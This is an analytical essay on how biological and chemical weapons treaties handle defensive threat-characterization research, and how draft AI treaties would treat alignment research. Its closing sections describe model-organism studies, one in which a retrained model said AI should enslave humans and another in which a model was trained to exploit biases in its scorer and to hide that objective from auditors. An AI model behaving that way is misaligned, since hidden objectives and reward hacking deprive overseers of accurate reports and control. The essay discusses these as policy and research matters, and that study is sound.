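A vaccine that stops ordinary anthrax may fail against an altered strain, and the only way to be sure is to test it against that strain. *Biological threat characterization research* (Petro and Carus, 2005) starts from the idea that assessments of biological threats should guide governments' choices about which vaccines and detectors to pay for. Intelligence reports rarely contain enough detail to guide those choices. Gerald Parker, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Goodman (2004), in *Biodefense cost and consequence*, that laboratory work would fill gaps in what the government knew about threats and its own vulnerabilities.

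The argument is much older than the BWC. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) traces it to a committee of American scientists who reported in 1942 that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". The Allies knew little about German and Japanese germ weapons, so they assumed the enemy had already done whatever was technically possible. Germany turned out to have no such programme, and Japan had used cruder methods than the Allies expected. The American and British programmes were larger and more sophisticated than Japan's.

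The offensive work did surprisingly little for defence. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons, but by Okutani's count it considered only two vaccines safe and effective, those against anthrax and tularaemia. The one successful vaccine of the war years protected cattle against rinderpest. An American and Canadian team developed it before anyone asked to study the virus as a weapon.

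After President Nixon ended the weapons programme in 1969, the Army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland worked openly, mostly on vaccines and treatments. Foreign scientists worked there, and Argentina helped develop and test a vaccine against a local haemorrhagic fever. The defensive programme's rules prohibited making a more virulent strain under any circumstances. David Huxsoll, the laboratory's commander in the 1980s, thought it would be absurd to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies.

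But the Soviet Union was altering germs during those years, and a laboratory that studied only natural germs could not know whether its vaccines would work against the altered ones. This is the best argument for threat characterization, though it applies much less to agents a defender has imagined than to agents an enemy has made.

### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been doing such work in secret. The article, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), described three projects.

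| Project | Agency | What it set out to learn | What it made | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | CIA | How well a Soviet-designed bomblet would spread germs | A partial copy, tested with harmless substitutes | Does the BWC allow a copy of a delivery device for defensive tests? |
| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Whether terrorists could build a germ factory from commercial equipment without attracting notice | A small plant that produced harmless substitutes | Does the plant count as equipment designed for hostile use? |
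| Jefferson, anthrax plan of 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Whether the American vaccine would stop an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported | No altered anthrax by the time of the article | Can a germ that may resist vaccines have a protective justification? |

The government argued that the work was legal because its purpose was defensive. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke made this argument the same day, in a briefing that appears in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She said the BWC allows purely defensive work and lets a state hold small quantities of a known agent to study protection against it. The treaty contains no rule about small quantities or known agents. Article I requires a justification for both type and quantity, so a small amount is easier to defend but not automatically legal.

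Jefferson fits that defence best. The Russian scientists had published their work in 1997, so the strain was not an American invention, and the Pentagon had good reason to worry about a vaccine it was giving to soldiers. It had first tried to get a sample from Russia. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, reports that the plan was to make a gram or less. He considers the project closer to permissible than the other two, though he still doubts that a military body can have a peaceful purpose in making anthrax resistant to a vaccine. That doubt seems excessive, because testing a vaccine against a strain requires having the strain. A better objection is that the CIA had earlier hesitated to do the same work because it had no specific report of an adversary trying to turn the strain into a weapon.

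Enemark calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable" because the Pentagon had assembled nearly everything needed to produce a biological weapon except the germ. This objection is fairly weak, because the treaty's paragraph on equipment covers devices designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, and a fermenter only makes them. The parts were also ordinary commercial goods. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, told The American Prospect that both Pentagon projects were permissible as defensive research.

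### Why Clear Vision was the hardest to justify

The CIA had heard that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomblets. The agency tried to buy one itself, failed, and built its own. Its lawyers approved the project on the grounds that its intent was defensive, and a joint review led by a White House lawyer reached the same conclusion. Officials debated the question again after the tests but could not reach a consensus. One State Department official argued that the treaty forbids even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

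Critics had the stronger argument, because the protective exemption in Article I covers agents but not delivery devices. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle used to stir paint. The rifle is still designed for shooting, even though its owner's intention is peaceful.

Intelligence officials stressed that the model lacked a fuse and other parts, and so could not have worked as a weapon. But the treaty bans "equipment" and "means of delivery" as well as complete weapons. If leaving out the fuse were enough, a government could build every component separately and call each one a defensive study. *Biological Threat Assessment*, an October 2004 article by the arms control researcher Tucker, reports that legal scholars thought the ban on delivery systems was made unconditional to stop violators from collecting the parts of a weapon under cover of defence.

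American law may have misled the officials. A 1990 statute bans biological agents and delivery systems "for use as a weapon", but its definition of that phrase excludes delivery systems held for protective purposes. The treaty has no such exception for delivery systems, and a government cannot use its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty.

Enemark cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, as explaining that the negotiators never meant to legitimise delivery devices for defence. But in 2001 Leonard told Miller and colleagues that research on munitions could be justified in some cases, and that the secret work as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. The treaty's wording is therefore better evidence against Clear Vision than Leonard's recollections.

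### Missing from the annual reports

The United States included none of the three projects in the confidence-building measures it submitted before the newspaper revealed the projects. Leaving out Jefferson is the easiest to excuse, since the reports cover the previous calendar year and the anthrax plan dates from early 2001. Clear Vision and Bacchus had been running longer. According to Tucker, the Bush administration seemed to imply that the reports covered only Defense Department work and not the CIA's. Excluding the CIA's work would leave a large loophole, and it would not explain why the reports left out Bacchus, which was a Defense Department project.

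Secrecy also prevented proper supervision inside the government. Former officials told the newspaper that the Pentagon had not reported Bacchus to the White House and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. Clarke said that agencies had consulted one another heavily on all the work, which is hard to reconcile with those accounts.

Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft protocol for a BWC inspectorate that summer. Under the protocol, inspectors could probably have visited the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that had tested the bomblet and was due to make the altered anthrax. Clarke denied any connection but also complained that the protocol would make biodefence very hard.

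Other governments reacted quietly. A European official told Brugger (*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*) that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The official also thought Washington would have been the first to accuse another country of cheating if it had found such projects there. In the United States, Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a gross misrepresentation.

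### The argument of 2004 and 2005

The dispute revived when the Department of Homeland Security planned a permanent facility for threat characterization, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick. In February 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, gave a talk whose slides listed the centre's tasks, from acquiring and modifying agents to packaging and dispersing them. Enemark points out that an offensive programme could describe its functions in the same words.

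Within months, *Biodefense crossing the line*, by Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, warned that the centre's work might look like a breach of the BWC. Spertzel had worked at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory and for the UN commission that investigated Iraq's weapons. Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, went further in an interview with Goodman. He thought that detailed computer modelling of attacks and production methods already crossed the line, and he asked what the centre could want to learn about packaging and dispersal that the old American weapons programme had not established.

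His question about dispersal is good. His view on modelling is harder to defend legally, because Article I does not mention research and a computer model contains no germs. It is more convincing as a warning about how such work looks from abroad. The US State Department's 2005 report on treaty compliance noted that Chinese military scientists had published studies of airborne bacteria, and warned that the techniques could have offensive uses. American scientists planned to study similar subjects at NBACC.

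Tucker made the fullest case against the programme, citing three dangers. The first is provocation. Governments cannot observe each other's intentions, so they respond to capabilities, and a country that sees the United States creating new pathogens may start similar work to avoid falling behind. The second is leakage, since a dishonest employee could smuggle out a culture in a small vial. The third is secrecy, because tighter security against leaks hides the work from foreigners, who then become more suspicious. A diagram in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), which reprints Tucker's article, shows this as a cycle that leads to a greater threat of bioterrorism and more American research to meet it.

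He also doubted that the research would be useful. Terrorists in 2004 were making crude attempts with familiar agents such as ricin, and a scientist who tries to predict an enemy's next invention tends to imagine what an American scientist would do. The Allies made this mistake in the Second World War.

The evidence for provocation is more anecdotal. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. They thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better. This suggests that suspicion can help sustain a weapons programme, and that openness may not help much, because the Americans really had stopped.

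Defenders of threat characterization replied that critics were judging it by its appearance. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US government's institute for infectious diseases, told Goodman that the Soviet Union had made anthrax in industrial quantities as a weapon and trained people to produce it, whereas American biodefence trained people to make countermeasures. Petro and Carus called the research a critical component of national biodefence. Okutani cites them for the point that publishing some investigations and results would itself carry significant risks.

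The case for some secrecy is strong. In one example, government researchers found a threat to the American water supply that a simple change to technical standards could fix. The Department of Agriculture issued the change without explaining why, which protected the public without revealing the weakness to terrorists. That example justifies hiding a particular weakness, but not the existence of a whole project, as the United States had done with Clear Vision. Tucker proposed listing every project in the annual reports, including secret ones, and leaving out the sensitive details.

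The two sides had nearly the same rule for which agents to make, although they sounded further apart. Tucker would have allowed tests against altered germs that another country had already made, if the president authorised each study after a review by several agencies. Parker said that NBACC would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, and would consider evaluating an enhanced germ only if validated information indicated that someone had made one. They differed on who decides whether the information is good enough, which matters because outsiders cannot check secret intelligence.

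Such a rule is also difficult to keep. The department's first risk assessment, in 2006, covered 28 human pathogens, only one of which was altered, a bacterium resistant to several drugs. Okutani reports evidence that such a strain already existed. Later assessments were due to include more altered agents, and even some that scientists might one day build from scratch. The assessments were done on paper, but part of NBACC's job was to do laboratory research where they lacked data. A programme that began with known threats could therefore move gradually towards hypothetical ones.

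### Who checks the work

The United States relies mainly on internal review to keep its biodefence within the treaty. By 2004, the Defense Department had a Compliance Review Group that examined the department's own projects. Tucker objected that the group did not answer to the National Security Council or the State Department, and that lawyers whose agency wants a project may feel pressure to find a loophole.

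The Department of Homeland Security created a group with the same name in August 2005. The department's deputy secretary chairs it, and the other members are the general counsel and the under secretaries for policy and for science and technology. According to Okutani, a project leader submits a project to the group by writing a summary and completing a checklist of 22 questions, such as whether the work will make an agent more harmful, whether it uses a high-containment laboratory and whether it involves any means of spreading agents. The summary must give exact quantities for chemicals and toxins but not for living germs.

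A compliance office then sorts the projects into three categories. Those that raise no concern get a short written summary. Those that might look suspicious, for example because they study how an agent spreads, also get a briefing at the group's meeting. The third category includes experiments on an official list of worrying types, as well as work whose quantities or equipment could raise questions about intent. The members must sign for each project in this third category.

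This procedure is more careful than the one that preceded Clear Vision. The department requires a review before it funds a project and again whenever the project changes significantly, and the assessors are independent of the scientists. But the group met only four times in its first two years and considered hundreds of projects, so it can have given most of them very little attention. The compliance office also belongs to the science directorate, which runs NBACC, and the head of that directorate sits on the group.

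A more specific flaw is that one question on the checklist covers only delivery systems "for use as a weapon", the phrase that American law defines to exclude protective work. A project leader copying a bomblet for defensive tests could honestly answer no. Another question covers any means of dissemination, so the reviewers would still learn of the device, but they might judge it by the looser American standard.

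In 2007 Battelle, which by then had the contract to run NBACC, set up a scientific council to review the centre's work. The council's members' names were not public, and it had no authority to recommend changes. The same year, a presidential directive created an interagency review group, much as Tucker had wanted, but the government did not reveal its membership or procedures. These arrangements may well prevent American officials from breaking the treaty carelessly, but they do little to reassure foreign governments, which cannot see the reviews and know that government lawyers also approved Clear Vision.

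### The anthrax letters

A week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters probably came from inside the biodefence system, and they increased support for biodefence spending.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and was in charge of a flask of spores that the laboratory used to test vaccines on animals. Investigators believed the spores in the letters descended from that flask. They suggested that one motive was fear for the vaccine programme's future. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February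 2010.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence. It reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, or decide whether he was guilty.

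Even with that uncertainty, the letters support Tucker's warning about insiders. Ivins had passed the checks that gave him access to dangerous germs, and he had helped the FBI examine evidence early in the investigation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the anthrax appears to have come from a defence laboratory with capabilities far beyond any terrorist's.

But the case is weaker evidence against threat characterization in particular. The spores came from a common, unenhanced strain, and a laboratory would need such spores for ordinary vaccine tests, so a ban on creating new pathogens would not have kept them from the sender. The insider risk applies to any defensive work with live agents, though altered germs would increase the harm an insider could do. Peter Gilligan, a microbiologist who helped plan American biodefence, told Goodman that the unaltered strain had killed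 almost half of those who developed inhalation anthrax, and that he was very uncomfortable with making such organisms worse.

Leaks can also happen by mistake. In June 2004 it emerged that a laboratory in Maryland had sent live anthrax to researchers in California who were expecting dead bacteria.

### Nerve agents in Brno and Iran

Chemical defence laboratories also need realistic threats. In 2016 Iranian chemists published a study of several compounds related to the Novichok nerve agents. They had made very small amounts to record each compound's mass spectrum, a pattern that laboratories need to recognise a poison in a sample. The OPCW added the Iranian data to its reference database. The protective purpose is clear, and because the chemists published their work, other governments could judge it for themselves.

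A Czech case became public in a much less orderly way. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, Russia's foreign ministry named the Czech Republic among the countries that might have produced the agent, and Czech ministers rejected the claim. President Miloš Zeman asked the intelligence services to investigate. In a television interview that May, he said that a military research institute in Brno had made a small quantity of a Novichok the previous November, tested it and destroyed it. The two Czech intelligence services disagreed about whether the substance counted as a Novichok, and Zeman sided with the one that said it did.

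Both cases came before the first Novichoks were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020, so the only legal question was whether the type and quantity fitted a protective purpose. A small batch made for tests and then destroyed fits easily. But the Czech government could not defend itself with an inspected production record, because the CWC had not required one.

Russian officials used Zeman's statement to argue that Russia was not the only possible source of the poison. They had also pointed to Porton Down, which is a few miles from Salisbury. The argument somewhat weakened any claim that only Russia could have made a Novichok, but it was not evidence that the Czech or British laboratory had supplied the poison, and it did not rebut Britain's other evidence against Russian military intelligence. It was still useful for spreading doubt, because a laboratory that can confidently identify a nerve agent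 has often handled some.

If the Brno institute repeated the work today with a listed Novichok, the Schedule 1 rules on sites, declarations and inspections would apply. Russia could still make the accusation in public, but the Czech government could cite the declarations and inspections in reply.

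## What draft AI treaties exempt

No treaty restricting AI development is in force. Efforts to negotiate one are at a very early stage, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July survey of how such a treaty might end. The existing drafts are proposals by researchers and campaigners, and governments would probably rewrite most of the clauses. But the drafts are the best evidence of how people who want to restrict AI would treat alignment research, though they contain little about it.

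### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The council would appoint a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body, which would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections.

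Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to retraining models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the main limit, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody could take back the released models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

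Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (AI chips made by Nvidia) would have to keep it at a declared site, under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a cluster small enough to go undeclared could run small experiments but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

An alignment researcher would face these rules under Article IV:

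| Kind of work | FLOP used in training | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an existing model | None | No approval |
| Small training run | Up to 10^22 | No approval |
| Medium training run | 10^22 to 10^24, or to 10^23 for a model older than the agreement | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, listed techniques only |
| Large training run | Above those limits | A carve-out |

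Much alignment research needs no approval under these rules. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, or examine its internal workings, without training anything. The allowance for small training runs resembles the CWC's rule for laboratories that make less than 100 g of a Schedule 1 chemical, except that the CWC's rule does not cover protective work.

Medium runs face much stricter rules. The researcher's government would have to report all the code and data in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. The Technical Body could also pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This could cause problems for research on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. A successful experiment would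 produce worrying behavior, which would give the Technical Body grounds to pause the run. The draft does not require officials to let such a run continue, though sensible ones would.

Article II of the MIRI draft treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual aim. A good purpose can justify exceeding the limits only if the Technical Body has accepted it beforehand, whereas the CWC does not require prior acceptance of a permitted purpose.

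### Carve-outs and the whitelist

None of the fifteen articles gives alignment research a standing exemption. The closest provision is Article IV(4), which lets the Technical Body authorise carve-outs for activities "such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and for others that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a medium run. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a carve-out.

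"Safety evaluations" covers only part of alignment research. An evaluation measures how a model behaves, while alignment researchers also try to change its behaviour, usually by training it. The Director-General could approve their work as one of the other safe activities. But training a very capable model to test whether a new technique controls it is not obviously safe, because the result isn't known in advance. Article IV also sets no deadline for deciding on a carve-out and no procedure for appealing a refusal.

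Under the CWC, by contrast, a defence ministry that wants 6 kg of nerve agent to test filters has to declare the work and accept inspections, but it does not need the OPCW's permission. There is a reasonable argument for being stricter with AI. Chemists know roughly what a kilogram of sarin can do, whereas Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A fixed allowance for alignment research could therefore permit a dangerous model by accident. But requiring case-by-case permission could let either the United States or China block every large alignment experiment, perhaps only because it feared that the other would learn more from the results.

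A carve-out might not be enough to permit alignment research, either. Article IV(5) restricts all runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. The list helps inspectors because an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run suggests that someone has been doing forbidden research. But alignment researchers often want to try new training techniques. The draft does not clearly exempt carved-out research from the whitelist, so a team with a new method for making models honest might also have to get the method listed. The team could collect evidence in small runs first, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a more capable one.

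### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII restricts research directly, including small experiments that Article IV does not restrict. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability level by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would fit under the cap in two years.

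The article covers four kinds of research:

- Training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it.
- Methods that would let someone train such a system outside monitored sites, or evade the FLOP limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

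A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the researcher's government monitored it and made it available for review. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Alignment research is therefore legal under Article VIII unless it has one of the listed effects. A method for detecting lies from a model's internal activity would probably be legal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been a harder case when it was new, because it also made models more capable. The controlled category would suit such research because it allows supervised work, but the draft does not assign alignment research to it. Much would depend on how officials interpreted "significantly" and "dramatically".

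Article VIII explicitly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but does not mention alignment. Drug companies would therefore have a clearer right to continue their work than alignment researchers, whose success is supposed to make the ban unnecessary. Scher and colleagues do not explain the omission, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble to build powerful AI systems and have them do the alignment research. They may have worried that a general exemption for alignment research could give companies with such plans a legal reason to build these systems.

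The Director-General could also change the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk, although the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. By contrast, chemical defence laboratories had 180 days before the 2019 additions to Schedule 1 took effect. The faster procedure makes sense for a field that changes as quickly as AI, but it could make an alignment team's project illegal halfway through.

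MIRI has not yet settled which research a treaty should restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves that question "out of scope". It is reasonable to study verification separately, but inspectors could not judge most alignment projects until someone had defined the restrictions.

### How the draft changed

An earlier version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article IV* has the same FLOP limits, but a carve-out requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. On a council of two, both versions require both members to accept a carve-out, though under the later one they need only not veto it. The difference would grow with the council. With six members, four could approve an alignment experiment under the earlier rule even if the United States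 or China objected, whereas one objection would stop it under the later rule.

The earlier version also let a proposed medium run go ahead if the inspecting agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but governments could appeal against excessive delays. The November draft instead requires written approval from both countries' inspectors. This makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead, but it also lets an inspector block an experiment by doing nothing.

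The November draft, however, restricts less research. The earlier *Article VIII* restricted any improvement to frontier training methods that would increase capabilities or efficiency, even slightly. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which could have covered the work of some alignment researchers who hope to replace today's neural networks with systems that are easier to understand. The November draft restricts such research only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification.

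### What MIRI took from older treaties

MIRI relies mainly on American secrecy laws as precedents for its limits on research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using their own inventions, and export rules restricted the spread of cryptography until 1996. These laws mostly control who may have information, whereas Article VIII would stop anyone from discovering it. MIRI also cites a closer precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, though that agreement was voluntary.

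The draft borrows mostly procedures from the CWC, including challenge inspections and a process for questioning a member about suspected violations. It shortens the deadlines, giving a member five days instead of ten to answer a question and 24 hours to open a suspected site. But a challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own laboratories. This requirement is closer to the Security Council veto under the BWC than to the CWC's rule for challenge inspections.

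Scher and colleagues take the idea of regular review conferences from the BWC. They do not cite the protective exemption in either convention, although it is the most obvious precedent for letting safety research continue under a ban.

### Three other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the same main limit as the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP, and regulates AI systems from 10^21 FLOP upwards. It has no exemption for safety research either, and it is stricter in that it bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from examining an existing frontier model, which the MIRI draft allows.

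Miotti would give research on powerful systems to a new international agency, which would study how to control them. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This is somewhat like the CWC's single small-scale facility, but with one institution for the whole world instead of one site per state. Concentrating the work would make it easier to supervise. However, the treaty only commits its members to negotiate about creating the agency, and the ban would take effect whether or not those negotiations had finished. The agency would also judge the success of its own research.

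*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a colleague, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let companies keep developing AI by default. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate models above it during development. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure its development stopped. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises the main recommendations.

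Safety research would need no exemption until a pause began. After that it might, because retraining a model to remove a dangerous tendency could count as developing it further, and the main recommendations do not settle this. They do reject an exemption for an international research institute, which several earlier proposals had included, so safety researchers would have to satisfy the same auditors as everyone else. This removes the incentive to relabel ordinary development as safety work, but a pause could also stop the experiments that might show how to make the model safe.

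Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legislation instead of a treaty. His outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Alignment research could mostly continue inside the companies that build the models, without a special exemption. That would suit Anthropic, which both builds models and does alignment research, but it also avoids the need to separate the two activities.

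The speed limit could still require a distinction between alignment research and building the next model. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. A model that designs better honesty training for its successor is doing alignment research but also helping to build the next model. A law with a waiting period would have to specify whether that is allowed during the wait.

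### Who makes the progress that ends the ban

Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, and under the MIRI draft, lifting the restrictions depends partly on alignment research. Its suggested conditions include a field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The BWC and CWC are permanent, and both bans could continue unchanged even if mask research made no progress for fifty years.

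Finke reviewed termination clauses in older treaties, including the BWC, and found none that specified how members would know the treaty had achieved its purpose, so an AI treaty would need a new kind of clause. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. A condition based on safety progress is more accurate but harder to verify, because experts may disagree about whether researchers have met it.

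Finke sketches several possible conditions. One is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. Another is that a system produces no harmful output even when skilled testers try to provoke it, which is still difficult to achieve. In one public challenge, several testers found strategies within five days that defeated a system on all ten test cases. A third is that researchers can explain a model's outputs completely from its internal workings.

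For the second and third conditions, the system would also have to exceed a set level of capability, so success with a toy model would not count. Researchers could do some of the work on models that existed before the treaty. But making a model resist determined testers usually involves retraining it, and without an exemption, the MIRI draft would limit that retraining to 10^23 FLOP. If that was too little, the ban could prevent the research needed to lift it.

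A generous exemption also has a drawback, because companies that wanted to resume development would have a strong reason to make their research look successful. Finke expects them to work hard to meet a condition for resuming, whether or not that reduces the risk. Others might try to keep the treaty in force after AI had become safe to develop. Under the MIRI draft, the American or Chinese government could do this quietly by vetoing the carve-outs researchers needed to produce evidence for lifting the ban.

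Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions for relaxing the treaty. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. One advantage of waiting is that negotiators could see how the restrictions were affecting safety research before they made the treaty's future depend on that research. But researchers would also need permission to work during those five years, and the recommendation does not include an exemption for them. If the researchers made little progress and the parties still disagreed, the treaty could expire with the danger unresolved.

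## Whether a purpose test would work for alignment research

Both conventions permit defensive work by asking what it is for, and an AI treaty could ask the same of alignment research. A clause modelled on Article I of the BWC might read:

> Each member undertakes never to train or keep AI models above the treaty's limit, of types and in quantities that have no justification for alignment research.

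The CWC's definition of protective purposes suggests a stricter version:

> A member may train or keep an AI model above the treaty's limit only for purposes directly related to making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and only if the model's type and size are consistent with those purposes.

Both clauses are illustrations and come from no actual draft.

### Three projects under the two clauses

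Suppose three teams want to work with models above the limit. An interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, searches an existing model for signals that accompany lying. A training team develops a way to reward a model for following long instructions exactly, which makes the model more obedient and more skilful. A model-organism team trains a model to deceive its users so auditors can practise detecting the deception.

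| Project | BWC-style clause | CWC-style clause | Likely capability effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on an existing model | Allows it | Allows it if the study addresses a safety question | Usually small |
| Training method that improves obedience and skill | Allows it | Allows it | Possibly large |
| Model organism built to deceive | Allows it | Allows it if the model tests a defence, doubtful if the flaw is only imagined | Small, unless the model is very capable |

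The BWC-style clause allows all three projects because each team has a justification. An inspector could still object to the quantity, for example if the model-organism team trained fifty large deceptive models when five would do.

The CWC-style clause is narrower. It would probably exclude building a much more capable model to do alignment research, since the benefit depends on what the model later discovers. It might also exclude a study of how a model does arithmetic, which has no direct connection with obedience. A model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw, qualifies when it is used to test a particular detector, just as nerve agent is used to test a filter. If the team builds it only because such a flaw might appear one day, the connection to protection is more speculative, as it is when a laboratory makes a new agent because an enemy might have it.

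The training method passes easily under both clauses. It is directly related to alignment research, which aims to get models to do what their developers ask, and neither clause mentions the gain in skill. The stricter clause limits the size of the model on which the team tests the method, but any company that learns of the method can apply it to a larger model. Inspectors can check that a stock of nerve agent has not grown, but they have no comparable way to limit the use of a training method.

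The stricter wording therefore creates problems for the two projects that are less likely to make AI more powerful, but not for the training method.

### Model organisms and altered germs

Model organisms are the part of alignment research that most resembles threat characterization, since researchers make a specimen of the thing they fear.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code containing security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. Later that year Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, in models with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than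 a thousand times fewer than DeepSeek's V3 has. Developers learned that a narrow fault in training data can make a model behave badly in general, and other researchers gained small models in which they could study the effect with little computing power.

Another 2025 experiment tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with hidden behaviours. The team that failed had no access to the training data. This matters for treaty inspectors because a government may be more willing to let them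 question a model than to hand over its training data.

Both experiments fit a purpose test well. Their design makes the defensive aim clear, and the researchers published their results, so outsiders can judge the work.

American officials and their critics nearly agreed on a rule that an altered germ should be made only if someone else had already made it. That rule would work badly for alignment research. A flaw in an AI model can arise by accident in ordinary training, without an enemy creating it, and researchers who waited to see it in a widely used system would be too late to prevent the harm.

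Such a rule is also less necessary. The danger from a deceptive model depends mostly on how capable it is, whereas an altered germ is dangerous because of the alteration. A half-billion-parameter model that recommends enslaving humanity is too weak to do it. A deceptive model as capable as the best commercial systems would be much more worrying, and an insider could steal a copy, just as one could steal a vial of spores.

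### Where the gas mask comparison fails

Unlike better gas masks, better alignment methods can make the technology they protect against more capable. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers disagree about what counts as safety.

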